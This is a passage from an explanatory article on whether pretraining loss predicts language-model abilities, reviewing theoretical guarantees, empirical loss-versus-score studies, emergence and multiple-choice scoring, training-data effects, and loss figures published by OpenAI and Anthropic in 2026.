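| 1 token in 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 1,000 |

Guessing uniformly at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so an upper limit of 250 nats or more on a task's excess loss is almost no constraint. To guarantee an excess loss below 0.1 nats on a task that makes up one token in a million, the excess loss averaged over all tokens would have to be below 10⁻⁷ nats. By the Chinchilla scaling law, that would take about 10⁴¹ times the computation used to train Chinchilla, or 10³⁵ times with the corrected constants.

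These limits allow for the worst case, in which all of a model's errors fall on one task. But real tasks overlap: arithmetic, for example, appears in invoices, recipes and physics papers, and a model that learns it from one may be able to use it in the others. The weighted sum treats tasks as unrelated, so it can't show whether this happens.

A model can also get worse at a single task while its average loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked a small model, Pythia 160M, on a test that required choosing which of two names completes a sentence, such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, the model's loss on general text fell at every checkpoint, from 3.734 to 2.677, while its accuracy on the names dropped below the 50% expected from guessing and then recovered.

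Even a model with no excess loss would only match what people write. If 30% of pages repeat a popular misconception after "the answer is", the best possible predictor gives the misconception a 30% probability.

A test may also differ from the text that resembles it. GPT-2 correctly predicted the last word of 53% of the passages in a test called LAMBADA. Most of its wrong answers were reasonable next words that could not have ended the sentence, and nothing in its input indicated that the word had to be the last. When Radford and colleagues filtered out very common words such as "the", accuracy rose to 63% without any change to the model or its loss.

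### Classification as sentence completion

In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) prove a theorem about tasks that ask for a label instead of a text. Their example is deciding whether a film review is favourable. They add "This movie is" to the end of the review and compare the probabilities of words such as "good" and "boring" as the next word.

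More generally, we can give every word in the vocabulary a weight, which is positive if the word suggests a favourable review and negative if it suggests an unfavourable one. We multiply each word's probability by its weight and add up the results, and the sign of the total is the predicted label. Saunshi and colleagues assume that some set of weights, none larger than B in size, would work well with the true probabilities of human text, giving an average classification loss of at most τ. They prove that with a model's probabilities, the classification loss is at most

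τ + B × √(2ε ÷ γ)

Here ε is the model's excess loss on generic text, and γ measures how well generic text represents the task. Each text in the task must be at least γ times as common in generic text as in the task.

The proof first uses Pinsker's inequality to bound how far the model's weighted total can be from the true one, given the excess loss on each text. It then divides by γ in case all the model's errors fall on the reviews. Finally, the classification loss can't change by more than the weighted total does.

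Suppose that after a favourable review and "This movie is", people write "good" 20% of the time and never "bad", and that the reverse is true after an unfavourable review. The hinge loss, a standard measure, is zero if the weighted total of the word probabilities is at least 1 for favourable reviews and at most −1 for unfavourable ones. Weights of +5 for "good" and −5 for "bad" meet this condition, so B is 5 and τ is 0. The share of wrong labels is never higher than the hinge loss. If generic text consisted entirely of such examples, γ would be 1, and an excess loss of 0.0002 nats would guarantee that at most 10% of labels were wrong.

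But γ is far below 1. If reviews made up 1% of text and averaged 200 tokens, only about one position in 20,000 would be the end of a review. The excess loss would then have to be 10⁻⁸, and lower still because few reviews continue with "This movie is". Leaving those words out doesn't help much, because the next word then usually starts a new sentence. If "good" and "bad" had a probability of 1% instead of 20%, B would rise to 100, and the required excess loss would be 400 times lower for the same γ.

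The square root also slows progress, because halving the guaranteed error above τ requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter.

The assumption about words holds up well in experiments. Saunshi and colleagues classified sentences from film reviews using the probabilities a small GPT-2 assigned to about 30 relevant words. This got 83% right, or 85% with a prompt added. Using only one or two words per class gave 79%, while further training the whole model on the task gave 91%. On news articles in four categories, the relevant words gave 84% and further training gave 95%.

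The model's internal features did better than its word probabilities on both tasks, and the theory doesn't fully explain why. GPT-2 small computes the probabilities of about 50,000 tokens from a 768-number summary of the preceding text, so it cannot represent every possible set of probabilities. In a second theorem, Saunshi and colleagues measure the excess loss against the best model with the same limitation, but the guarantee then covers only tasks whose weights also fit within that limitation.

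The theorem covers a single decision about a text that someone else has written. It does not apply to writing a proof or a program, where the model makes thousands of decisions. It also guarantees only that suitable weights exist. The weights for "good" and "bad" are obvious, but for most tasks someone has to find the weights from labelled examples.

### Skills that occur together

A short text usually requires several skills at once. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use this to argue that a model's errors cannot all be concentrated in a few skills. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who feared violence, a reader has to resolve the pronoun, understand "because", and know that demonstrations can turn violent.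 People are certain that it was the councilmen, so if a model considers both groups equally likely, its entire loss on the question, ln 2 or 0.69 nats, is excess loss.

Arora and Goyal draw a graph with skills on one side and texts on the other, and connect each text to the k skills it requires. They test whether a model understands a text with multiple-choice questions like the one about the councilmen. The model's competence at a skill is the share of the connected texts that it understands. They make two main assumptions:

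1. The model's loss on the questions stays close to its excess loss on ordinary text, to within about 10%.
2. The skills that each text requires are a random selection from all skills.

Suppose each text has one question and the model's average loss on the questions is 0.05 nats. If a loss of 0.5 nats or more counts as a failure, the model can fail on at most 10% of the texts. If each text required only one skill, those failures could wipe out 10% of all skills completely. But if each text requires eight, a skill is wiped out only if the model fails on every text that needs it, whatever other skills those texts need. Failures on 10% of the texts can then wipe out only about 1.3% of the skills, whichever texts the model gets wrong.

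The theorem extends this to partial failure. Let θ be the share of texts the model fails. Then at least a share 1 − α of the skills fail on at most βθ of their texts, provided that

k × θ × KL(αβ ‖ α) > H(θ)

H(θ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and the KL divergence compares coins with probabilities αβ and α. The right side measures how many ways there are to choose the failed texts. The left side measures how unlikely any one choice is to be concentrated on a share α of the skills. If the left side is larger, and there are many more possible texts than skills, almost certainly no such choice exists.

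The resulting guarantee covers at least 80% of skills. For each of them, the table gives the largest share of its texts on which the skill can fail.

| Texts failed overall | 4 skills per text | 8 skills per text | 16 skills per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 56% | 45% |
| 10% | 40% | 31% | 24% |
| 5% | 21% | 16% | 13% |

The guarantee is stronger for texts that require more skills, so Arora and Goyal predict that models learn skills more effectively from complex text, provided the loss falls as fast on it as on simpler text. But at Chinchilla's excess loss of 0.25, the model could fail on up to half the texts, and with eight skills per text, the theorem gives no guarantee for 80% of skills.

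Their more surprising result is that when the excess loss halves, the old guarantee for single skills holds for pairs of skills. To prove this, they join the texts in random pairs and count a pair as failed if the model fails either text. Halving the failure rate for single texts therefore brings the failure rate for pairs down to at most the old rate for single texts. Each pair of texts contains k random pairs of skills, so the same theorem applies with pairs of skills in place of single skills.

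Under the Chinchilla law, making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss. Suppose a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at most of 10,000 skills. After three such tenfold increases, which bring the training data to 10 trillion tokens, the model should be as good at most combinations of eight of those skills. There are more than 10²⁷ such combinations, so the training text can contain only a negligible fraction of them. If the assumptions hold, the model must be able to combine skills in ways it has never seen.

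The assumption of random mixing is the weakest part of the argument, since matrix algebra appears with calculus much more often than with city councils. Arora and Goyal allow for this by dividing text into clusters, such as news, science and code, and assuming random mixing only within each cluster. But the total loss is a weighted sum over clusters. If mathematics is 1% of all text, a model could fail every mathematical text while failing only 1% of texts overall. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that their theory cannot predict how quickly the loss falls in each cluster.

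The link between questions and excess loss is also doubtful because, as noted earlier, a high excess loss can come entirely from misjudging synonyms. Arora and Goyal do prove that, at each point in a text, the excess loss limits the error rate on some yes-or-no question. But the question is which of two long lists contains the next word, which is a poor test of understanding. Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers most skills without identifying which ones, so a particular task may depend on a skill it doesn't cover.

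### Good answers that sampling can find

Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning only need a base model to produce good answers occasionally. *The Coverage Principle*, by Chen and colleagues, defines a model as having good coverage if it makes only a small share of good answers at least N times less likely than they should be.

They prove that coverage determines how well repeated sampling works, if someone can recognise the correct answers. Suppose the good answers come from an expert, and the model gives 5% of them at most a hundredth of the probability that the expert does. With about 920 attempts per question, the model's success rate will be within 6 percentage points of the expert's. With only 50 attempts, it will fall at least 2.5 points short on at least one task.

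The design of the graph task mentioned earlier explains why coverage sometimes got worse as the loss fell. A small transformer had to find a path between two points, and at two steps it could choose between two nodes that both led to the end. In the training data, these choices followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. Each graph contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but this was too hard for the model to work out. Coverage was best partway through training, when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well. The model then lowered its loss further by favouring the common rule, which made it worse on graphs that followed the rare one.

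A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose every problem has two candidate answers. The first is right for 90% of problems, but the model can't tell which ones.

| Probability the model gives the two answers | Loss per problem (nats) | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.325 | 82% | 95.7% |
| 99% and 1% | 0.470 | 89% | 90.8% |

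The undecided model has the highest loss and performs worst on the first attempt, but it performs best when sampled eight times. The loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, but those probabilities don't give the best results for either one attempt or eight.

Coverage can also be good when the loss is very high. Suppose one text in 10,000 is of a rare kind, and a model learns only from the frequencies in 1,000 training texts. There is a 90% chance that the training texts don't include the rare kind. The model then gives it a probability of zero, which makes the expected loss infinite, but still covers all but one text in 10,000. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which coverage improves with more training data at a rate that doesn't depend directly on the length of the answers. Like the guarantee from Foster and colleagues, their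 main theorem assumes that one of the candidate models matches the true distribution exactly.

Nobody can measure coverage directly, because it depends on the true probabilities of human text. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between saved versions of a model. For each pair, they count how often one version gives a real answer at least N times the probability that the other does. They then choose the version that falls this far behind least often against its toughest opponent. In the graph experiment, this method picked better versions for repeated sampling than choosing the lowest loss did.

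This argument concerns answers like those in the training text, so the text has to contain good ones. Restricting attention to correct answers can multiply the uncovered share by ten if 10% of the answers people write are correct, and by a million if one in a million is. Chen and colleagues also assume that the questions asked after pretraining come from the same distribution as those in the training text. Without that assumption, the bound includes another factor for questions that are rare in the text.

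They prove their results for picking the best of several attempts and leave open exactly what reinforcement learning requires. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) summarises studies in which reinforcement learning made models better on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems than the trained models when given many attempts. In one study, by Yue and colleagues, problems that only the trained model could solve made up at most 1% of two mathematics tests. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites other work in which reinforcement learning did produce new abilities, and considers the question unsettled.

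*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics sometimes increased the number of problems a model solved and sometimes reduced it. A Qwen base model solved 27 of 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at least once in 1,024 attempts, but solved 25 after the training. On the 2025 questions, the same training raised Qwen's score from 23 to 25 but lowered that of Google's Gemma from 20 to 18.

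Differences this small may be luck. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that a model given many attempts can guess a correct answer by accident if there are few possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Of the two 2024 questions that Qwen lost, the base model had answered one correctly only three times and the other only once. It is harder to explain by guessing why the trained model was right 24 times on a 2025 question about an area when the base model never was. Coverage therefore looks like a good guide to what reinforcement learning can achieve, but not a strict limit.

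### Which steps are theorems

| Argument | What is proved | What is assumed about text |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks inside text | A limit on each task's excess loss | The task makes up a large enough share of the text |
| Sentence completion | A limit on classification errors | The likely next words reveal the label, and similar texts are common |
| Combined skills | Failures spread over most skills and combinations | Texts mix skills at random, and misunderstandings track excess loss |
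| Coverage | How many attempts are enough to find good answers | People write good answers often enough, to similar questions |

Nobody has combined these results into one theory. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) discusses sentence completion and coverage together, and notes that there is no common framework for what models learn from prediction and how this helps with different tasks.

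For a rare task, the theorems guarantee very little at any loss that developers are likely to reach. An optimist has to assume that training does not concentrate a model's errors on that task. Saunshi and colleagues show that if the errors were random and unrelated to the text, γ in their formula would in effect be close to 1. The excess loss of 10⁻⁸ in the film example would then become 0.0002.

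Whether errors spread this way depends on more than the loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared models whose pretraining losses were almost equal and found that the larger ones did better on other tasks. Continuing to train a model after its loss had stopped falling also tended to help. A guarantee that depends only on the loss is the same for all these models, so it can't explain the differences between them. The paper attributes these differences to the training method, which tends to favour some models over others with the same loss.

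## Measured links between loss and task scores

The theorems do not rule out two models with the same loss having very different abilities, but researchers can measure whether this happens. They train many models, record each one's loss on general text and its scores on standard tests, and plot the scores against the loss. If loss determines ability, models of every size will lie on a single curve.

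### One curve for models of different sizes

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved copies throughout training and gave each copy 12 tests, including trivia questions, reading comprehension, exam questions and mathematical word problems. Copies with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size. On the trivia test, the correlation between loss and score was −0.994, where −1 would mean that every point lay on a straight line.

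Du and colleagues then trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens, and most of these fell on the same curves. They also read results for Meta's first LLaMA models off published charts. Those models were trained on different text, so their losses are not directly comparable with those of the other models. LLaMA models of different sizes mostly fell on a single curve of their own, and the exception was the largest model early in its training.

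Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, fitted a formula to this kind of curve. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and averaged each model's error rate over 17 tasks:

average error = a − b × e^(−c × loss)

The constants a, b and c must be fitted to data. With invented values of 0.8, 3 and 1, a loss of 3.0 gives an error rate of 65%, a loss of 2.5 gives 55% and a loss of 2.0 gives 39%. The first reduction of half a nat lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points and the second lowers it by 16, so under this formula equal reductions in loss remove more error as the loss falls.

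Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to six small training runs and used it to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took 20 times as much computation to train as all six together. For models trained on the RedPajama dataset, the prediction was off by 0.05% of the true error rate. Luck probably helped, since the prediction was off by 10.6% when they left out the largest of the six runs, and a prediction for a smaller model trained for much longer was off by 3.6%.

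In both studies, the models on any one curve shared their training data. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* compared 31 public base models from different developers, with different data, tokenizers and designs. To make the losses comparable, Huang and colleagues measured bits per character on text collected recently enough that most of the models probably had not trained on it. They paired web pages with knowledge tests, Python code with programming tests, and mathematics papers with mathematics tests. Across the general-purpose models, the average score on 12 tests correlated at −0.93 with the average bits per character, and a straight line predicted the scores with a typical error of 3.1 points.

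Huang and colleagues' straight line and Gadre and colleagues' exponential curve are hard to tell apart over a limited range of losses, so the two results do not conflict. Huang and colleagues limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context, so their result does not cover tasks involving long documents.

These models are all small or old by 2026 standards, but newer experiments have found the same pattern. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes and several ways of expanding the training data. All the runs fell on one curve when plotted against bits per byte on held-out text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence. They rely on it to draw conclusions about ability from the losses of models with as few as 4 million parameters, which are too weak for most tests.

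### When a smooth fall in loss looks like a jump

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from how researchers score the answers. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their argument that steady improvement can look like a jump if the score changes abruptly or out of proportion to the model's probabilities.

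A test that requires an exact answer shows how this happens, because every token of the answer is decisive. The table uses the earlier formula, in which the success rate is e^(−L) and L is the total loss on the decisive tokens.

| Loss per answer token (nats) | One-token answers correct | 20-token answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 0.7% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 8% |
| 0.0625 | 94% | 29% |
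| 0.031 | 97% | 54% |

The loss halves at every row. On a test of 1,000 questions with 20-token answers, the model in the first row would almost certainly score zero, as would any model with a higher loss. As loss fell, the score would show no progress for a long time and then rise rapidly. The underlying probability of a correct answer has no threshold, so a large enough test would detect the early progress. Gadre and colleagues point out that this relationship is a special case of their formula, in which a and b are 1 and c is the length of the answer.

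Du and colleagues found thresholds that this argument does not explain. On four of their tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. One of the four was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing gets 25%. They rescored the answers using the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can show very small improvements. This score also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2.

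Du and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Lower is better. The score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this improvement did not reflect knowledge. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75 without understanding the question. A model that gives 70% to an option picked at random and 10% to each of the others scores 1.02 on average. The score can therefore fall from 1.02 to 0.75 just because the model stops being confident in random answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that the choice between smooth and abrupt scores matters less than comparing each score with what guessing would achieve.

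Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests have thresholds because they are harder. A reading test with a similar format had no threshold, but its answers were in the passage provided, while the exam questions require broad knowledge. The evidence for the thresholds comes mainly from the three large models, since the 28 smaller ones scored close to chance on these tests. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' text and tokenizer, so we can't compare it with Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 or with any company's published figures.

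If thresholds like these are real, loss can predict a task score accurately below the threshold, but a developer whose models are all above it would see only flat scores and couldn't use them to predict when the scores will start to improve.

### The probability of wrong answers

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even without a threshold, because they depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a model that assigns the right answer 40% probability on a four-option question. The model answers correctly if the other 60% is spread evenly, with 20% on each wrong option, but incorrectly if one wrong option gets all of it. The loss on the right answer is 0.92 nats in both cases.

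Schaeffer and colleagues followed the calculation of a score step by step to see where predictability is lost, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice tests. For each question, they measured how closely the result correlated with the amount of computation used in training.

1. They started with the log probability of the right answer. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, about 90% of questions had a correlation with computation above 0.75.
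2. They rescaled the probabilities so that the available options added up to 1. Only about 40% of questions now had a correlation that high.
3. They marked each answer right or wrong, depending on which option had the highest probability. The correlations fell again.

The link between loss and task scores starts to weaken at the rescaling step, where the wrong options enter the calculation. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with the Brier score did not restore the link, because the Brier score also depends on the wrong options. The effects do not cancel out over many questions either. A model that assigns 40% probability to the right answer on every question could score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how it divides the other 60%.

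Researchers can avoid this difficulty by reporting the loss on the right answers instead of the number of correct choices. *The COUNT* (2026) does this for 74 versions of various tasks, because accuracy is too noisy for comparing small models. *InfoLaw* (2026) found that this kind of loss had a nearly linear relationship with task scores, at least in the range of models it tested.

A model's loss on right answers can fall without the model getting better at choosing them. Suppose a model learns what an answer to a science question usually looks like, and its probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 20%. Its loss on that answer falls from 4.6 nats to 1.6. If its probability for each of the three wrong answers also rises from 1% to 20%, it is still guessing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, though by very different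 amounts. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports a model whose loss on the right answers to ARC Challenge followed a smooth curve, although it never did better than chance on the test. This loss is so predictable partly because it leaves out the probabilities of the wrong answers, which a multiple-choice test compares with that of the right one.

### How training data changes the relationship

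Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied what shifts the curve relating loss on general text to loss on correct answers. They used more than 6,000 model checkpoints and changed one feature of the training at a time. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect on the curve. The tokenizer and architecture had little effect, while changing the training data shifted the curve substantially.

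The table shows their results for three models of the same design, each with 417 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a set of web pages selected for educational value, C4 is a more general set of web pages, and the Pile is a mixture of sources. All figures are losses, so lower is better.

| Training data | Five general texts | Right answers on five tests | Right answers on MMLU | Right answers on PIQA |
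|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 4.18 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 3.76 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on general text, but their losses on right answers differ by 0.74 nats. The model trained on the Pile predicts general text best but does much worse on the tests than the FineWeb-Edu model. The ranking of training sets also varies by test. Educational pages help most with MMLU's exam questions, while C4 is better for PIQA, which is about everyday physical tasks.

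Changing the model's design had a much smaller effect. A Mamba model and a Llama transformer, both trained on FineWeb-Edu, each reached a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that dataset. Their losses on right answers were 3.88 and 4.04. For the other two datasets, the two designs' losses differed by no more than 0.03.

The link between loss and task scores also depends on the text used to measure the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed Gadre and colleagues' models on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. At the same loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama scored better than models trained on C4, but at the same loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 scored better.

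This is probably because C4 is filtered for English, so models trained on it are poor at predicting code. If such a model has the same loss on code as one trained on a broader mixture, it is probably stronger overall and so does better on tests in English. Whether a comparison at equal loss is fair therefore depends on the text used to measure the loss.

Huang and colleagues found the same dependence. The correlation was much weaker when they compared scores on mathematics tests with loss on web pages, or scores on knowledge tests with loss on code. For MMLU, measuring loss on textbooks instead of web pages strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. For a task that involved solving mathematical problems with programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than loss on either alone.

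Changing the data partway through training can reverse the relationship between loss and task scores. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained in two stages on different data mixtures. During the first stage, test scores rose steadily as the training loss fell. In the second, versions of the model with lower final training losses scored worse, which the report attributes to a mismatch between the second mixture and the tests.

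### Single tests and averages

A model's average error over many tests is much easier to predict than its error on a single test. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of their 6.9-billion-parameter models to within 3%, but their predictions for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training data.

They had also selected their 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho examined all 46 and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or did not change.

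This figure depends on the models and tasks tested, so it is not the share of all abilities that loss can predict. The largest of Gadre and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters, and many of the 46 tasks were probably too hard for most of the models. Du and colleagues' thresholds suggest that some of the flat or noisy curves would have become regular at a lower loss. Experimental details also cause some of the irregularity. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell as loss decreased in Gadre and colleagues' data, but followed a clean trend in data from another group, which gave its models more answers to choose from. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second group's data because those models covered too narrow a range of losses.

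Chance also makes task scores harder to compare. On a test of 1,000 questions, the score of a model that would get half of all such questions right has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is larger than the effect of many changes in training. Averaging over tests reduces this noise. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that accuracy varied far more between training runs than the loss did, and that bits per byte on the right answers usually gave smoother curves than accuracy. Where those curves were smooth enough to show a clear best setting, it was the same setting that gave the lowest loss on general text.

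*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found a typical link between loss and task scores. All seven methods of varying the training text lowered the loss and raised the average score on five tests above the 41.0% achieved by a model trained without them. But ranking the methods by loss gave a different order from ranking them by average score. With only eight small models and five noisy tests, we can't tell which ranking is better.

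### Equal loss before tuning, different scores after

In most of these experiments, researchers tested the base model directly. People mostly use models that have had further training, and a base model's loss is a weaker guide to how well it will respond to that training.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* gives the clearest demonstration that models with the same loss can differ on downstream tasks. It used artificial text, so the researchers knew the text's true probabilities and could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models until they almost reached that loss, then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal features to identify parts of a sentence's grammar. In the table, the adversarial model was also trained to make its features less useful without raising its loss. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose only features are the true probabilities.

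| Model | Loss (lowest possible is 3.196) | Accuracy on one grammar task |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss but the lowest accuracy. The loss depends only on a model's output probabilities, but the classifier uses the features from which the model computes them, and many different features can lead to the same probabilities. Among models with nearly the same loss, classifiers using features from larger models were up to 6.9 points more accurate.

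The researchers connect this to flatness, or how little the loss rises when the model's parameters change slightly. They prove that, under certain conditions, the random noise in ordinary training pushes a model towards flatter solutions even after its loss has stopped falling. In their experiments, flatter models had more useful features. On another of the grammar tasks, the normally trained model was flatter, with less than half the curvature of the adversarial one, and scored 5.5 points higher.

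This evidence against loss as a measure is weaker for models that people use only by prompting. Two models that give the same probabilities for every continuation of a prompt will answer it equally well, even if their features differ. The experiments also used models that fill in missing words using the text on both sides, rather than autoregressive models. Du and colleagues add that language models are normally far from the lowest possible loss, where this effect is strongest. However, models with equal average losses can still differ in their probabilities, and tuning changes their parameters.

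Longer pretraining can make instruction tuning less successful. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the parameters becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues. The longer run used around 3,000 tokens per parameter, roughly 150 times Chinchilla's ratio, so the result may matter less for a large model trained closer to that ratio.

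Both studies found that a model does worse after further training, or yields less useful features, when small changes to its parameters do more harm. The loss doesn't measure this sensitivity, because evaluators compute it without changing the parameters. The studies appear to disagree about whether longer training helps. One trained models on simple artificial text until there was almost nothing left to learn, and the other trained a small model on a very large amount of real text.

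*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also found that the amount of weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the best model after tuning. Weight decay is a technique that keeps parameters small during training. The researchers tuned five groups of models to reason step by step. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better results, but in three of the groups, some models with a lower loss did worse than models with a higher one.

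### What made loss a good predictor

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what the researchers kept the same and how they measured ability.

| Study | Training data | Measure of ability | How well loss predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | The same for all their own models | Scores on 12 tests | Very well, except before the thresholds on four tests |
| Gadre and colleagues | The same within each comparison | Average error on 17 tasks | To within 3% for a larger model |
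| *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* | Different for each developer | Average score on 12 tests | To within about 3 points, using text close to the tests |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Changed deliberately | Loss on right answers | Well for each dataset, but with a different curve for each |
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | The same within each comparison | Each of 46 tasks separately | Regularly on 18 tasks |
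| *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* | Artificial text | Accuracy of a classifier or a tuned model | Poorly near the lowest possible loss |
| Springer and colleagues | More of it for one version | Scores after instruction tuning | More pretraining gave worse scores |

The hardest results to reconcile are those of Huang and colleagues, who found that models with different training data fall on one line, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found a separate curve for each training dataset. The choice of text used to measure loss explains part of the difference. A model trained on little mathematics will have a high loss on mathematics papers, so when the text resembles the test, the loss already reflects much of the effect of the training data.

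Testing models of very different strengths can also produce a strong correlation, even if training data moves each model a few points off the line. Huang and colleagues' general-purpose models differed greatly in overall strength and had between 6 billion and 72 billion parameters. DeepSeek's coding models are a likely example of training data moving scores off the line. They consistently scored above it in the coding results, and may have trained on material resembling the tests. Huang and colleagues also left three Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics after finding signs that those models had seen test questions during training. That was reasonable, but someone comparing new models may not know which ones to leave out.

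Models trained on the same data to the same loss can still differ in task scores if their designs differ. *SMELT* (2026) describes models that pass each token through the same layers several times and use only some of their parameters for each token. These models scored higher on tests than standard models with the same loss, and the advantage grew with model size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that design hardly affected the relationship between loss and task scores, but they compared only designs that were already common, and mostly tested small models.

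Loss is therefore most reliable for comparing base models that have similar designs and the same training data. It also works best when the text used to measure it is close to the tasks, and when the score is an average over many tests that the models can already partly do. The difference in loss must also be large enough that its effect on the scores exceeds their noise. A researcher choosing between two training methods can meet these conditions more easily than someone comparing rival companies' models, whose training data is usually secret. A company that changes its training data between models also has to check that its old curve relating loss to scores still applies.

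## Loss curves published by frontier developers in 2026

Leading developers rarely disclose their base models' losses, so most of the evidence linking loss to task scores comes from small or old models. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's losses for its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Microsoft published a single figure the same month, and Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December. These figures cover some of the strongest models, but the figures are few, and OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text.

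### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on held-out code from its own codebase. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, chose this set because the company relies on it most to judge pretraining progress.

| Log-perplexity | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Step-by-step reasoning that improved its answers |
| 0.76 | The model OpenAI was testing on open mathematical problems | Groundbreaking results |
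| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | New abilities that he cannot name |

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, is at 0.761 and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

GPT-4's log-perplexity of 0.91 corresponds to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and the better model's 0.76 to a choice among about 2.1. The small difference of 0.15 nats per token adds up to 150 nats over a file of 1,000 tokens, so the better model gives a typical file of that length about 10⁶⁵ times the probability that GPT-4 does.

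Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities, while prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly bring them out. If so, surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, which developers can track with a single number, the loss. Benchmarks eventually stop being informative, as most of those from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had by GPT-4, but Pachocki expects loss to remain useful. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them early warning of new abilities.

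Pachocki's most striking example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and it began to get one groundbreaking result after another once it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks a similar series of advances in pretraining research could come as soon as 2027.

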